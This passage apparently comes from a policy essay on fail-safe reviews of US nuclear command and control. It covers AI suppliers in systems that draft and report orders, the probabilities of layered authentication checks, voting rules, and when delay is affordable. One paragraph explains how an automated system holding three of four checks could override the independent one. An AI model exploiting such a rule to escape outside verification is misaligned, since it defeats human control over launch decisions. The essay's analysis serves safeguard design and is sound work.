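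According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2022 law behind the latest US review requires it to cover nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that assesses warnings of attack, so the review should include situation reporting as well as orders. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* recommends including scientists and private-sector experts and seeking proposals on procedures and policy as well as technology. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, goes further, with examples of safeguards that include limits on the president's sole authority and a way to destroy a missile launched by mistake.

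The findings of that review are not public, and it isn't clear whether Congress has heard them. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* states that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that Congress had not been briefed, and noted that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review or its plans for the findings. NTI's version is probably right, because NTI worked with Congress to get the review into law and was in a better position to know. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers looked at AI or shared suppliers.

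Even an excellent review would soon be out of date, because an AI supplier may replace its model several times a year. The two US reviews were about three decades apart. Any system that drafts, carries or reports would probably need a new review whenever its model changes.

### Every check can stop a real order

The main objection to adding checks comes from the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Suppose that each check wrongly rejects one valid order in 100, and that these rejections are unrelated. The chance that a valid order passes four checks is

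0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.961,

so the four together stop 3.9 percent of valid orders. The remaining 96.1 percent would be only just above the unacceptable level on the scale that, according to Hayes, STRATCOM uses for one of its radio links. The scale grades a link and not a set of checks, so the comparison is loose, but military planners would be unlikely to ignore a loss of that size.

Making the checks independent causes more valid orders to be rejected. If all four checks rejected valid orders for exactly the same reasons, they would all stop the same 1 percent. Separate checks are much better at catching false orders, but they also give a valid order four different ways to fail.

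In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes "the problem of redundancy problem", in which each extra precaution makes a system more complex. *Common-mode/common cause failure*, a review of nuclear safety research, attributes potential common-cause failures to the same added complexity. A new confirmation network would need its own codes, software and maintenance, and might share a contractor with the network it was supposed to check. This is another reason to move an existing check out of the drafting system's reach rather than create a new one.

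A voting rule, like the one for Minuteman crews, could reduce the number of valid orders lost. The table assumes that each check also misses one false order in 100.

| Rule | Valid orders stopped | False orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Four checks, all must pass | 3.9 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Four checks, any three must pass | About 1 in 1,700 | About 1 in 250,000 |

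If an automated system controls three of the four checks, a rule that allows one check to fail lets the system override the fourth, which is the only one that could have caught it. A voting rule would therefore have to make the outside check compulsory. That limits the apparently large benefit of allowing a failure, because an order would then be no more likely to get through than to pass the outside check.

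### When delay is affordable

A wrongly rejected order does less harm if there is time to send it again. When the president initiates the order, rather than responding to a warning of attack, no missiles are incoming, so staff have time to find the garbled character or the officer who didn't pick up the phone. If the errors are random, four checks that together stop 3.9 percent of valid orders would stop two attempts in a row only about once in 640 times. The delay from a read-back and a call on a separate line would do little harm in this situation, where these checks are also most useful, and even an hour's wait might be acceptable.

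When the military wakes the president, a second attempt to authenticate the order may come too late for the land-based missiles. Only checks that take seconds, such as the sealed card and a short read-back, are worth insisting on then. Submarines at sea and bombers in flight can wait for fuller confirmation even during an attack, so only the missiles in silos need the short procedure.

An automated report of an attack shouldn't be enough to decide which procedure applies, because a false report would then switch off the slower checks just when they were needed. Officers could instead require satellite and radar data to agree, reading both directly rather than through the system's merged picture. However, waiting for the radars could use up about ten minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight.
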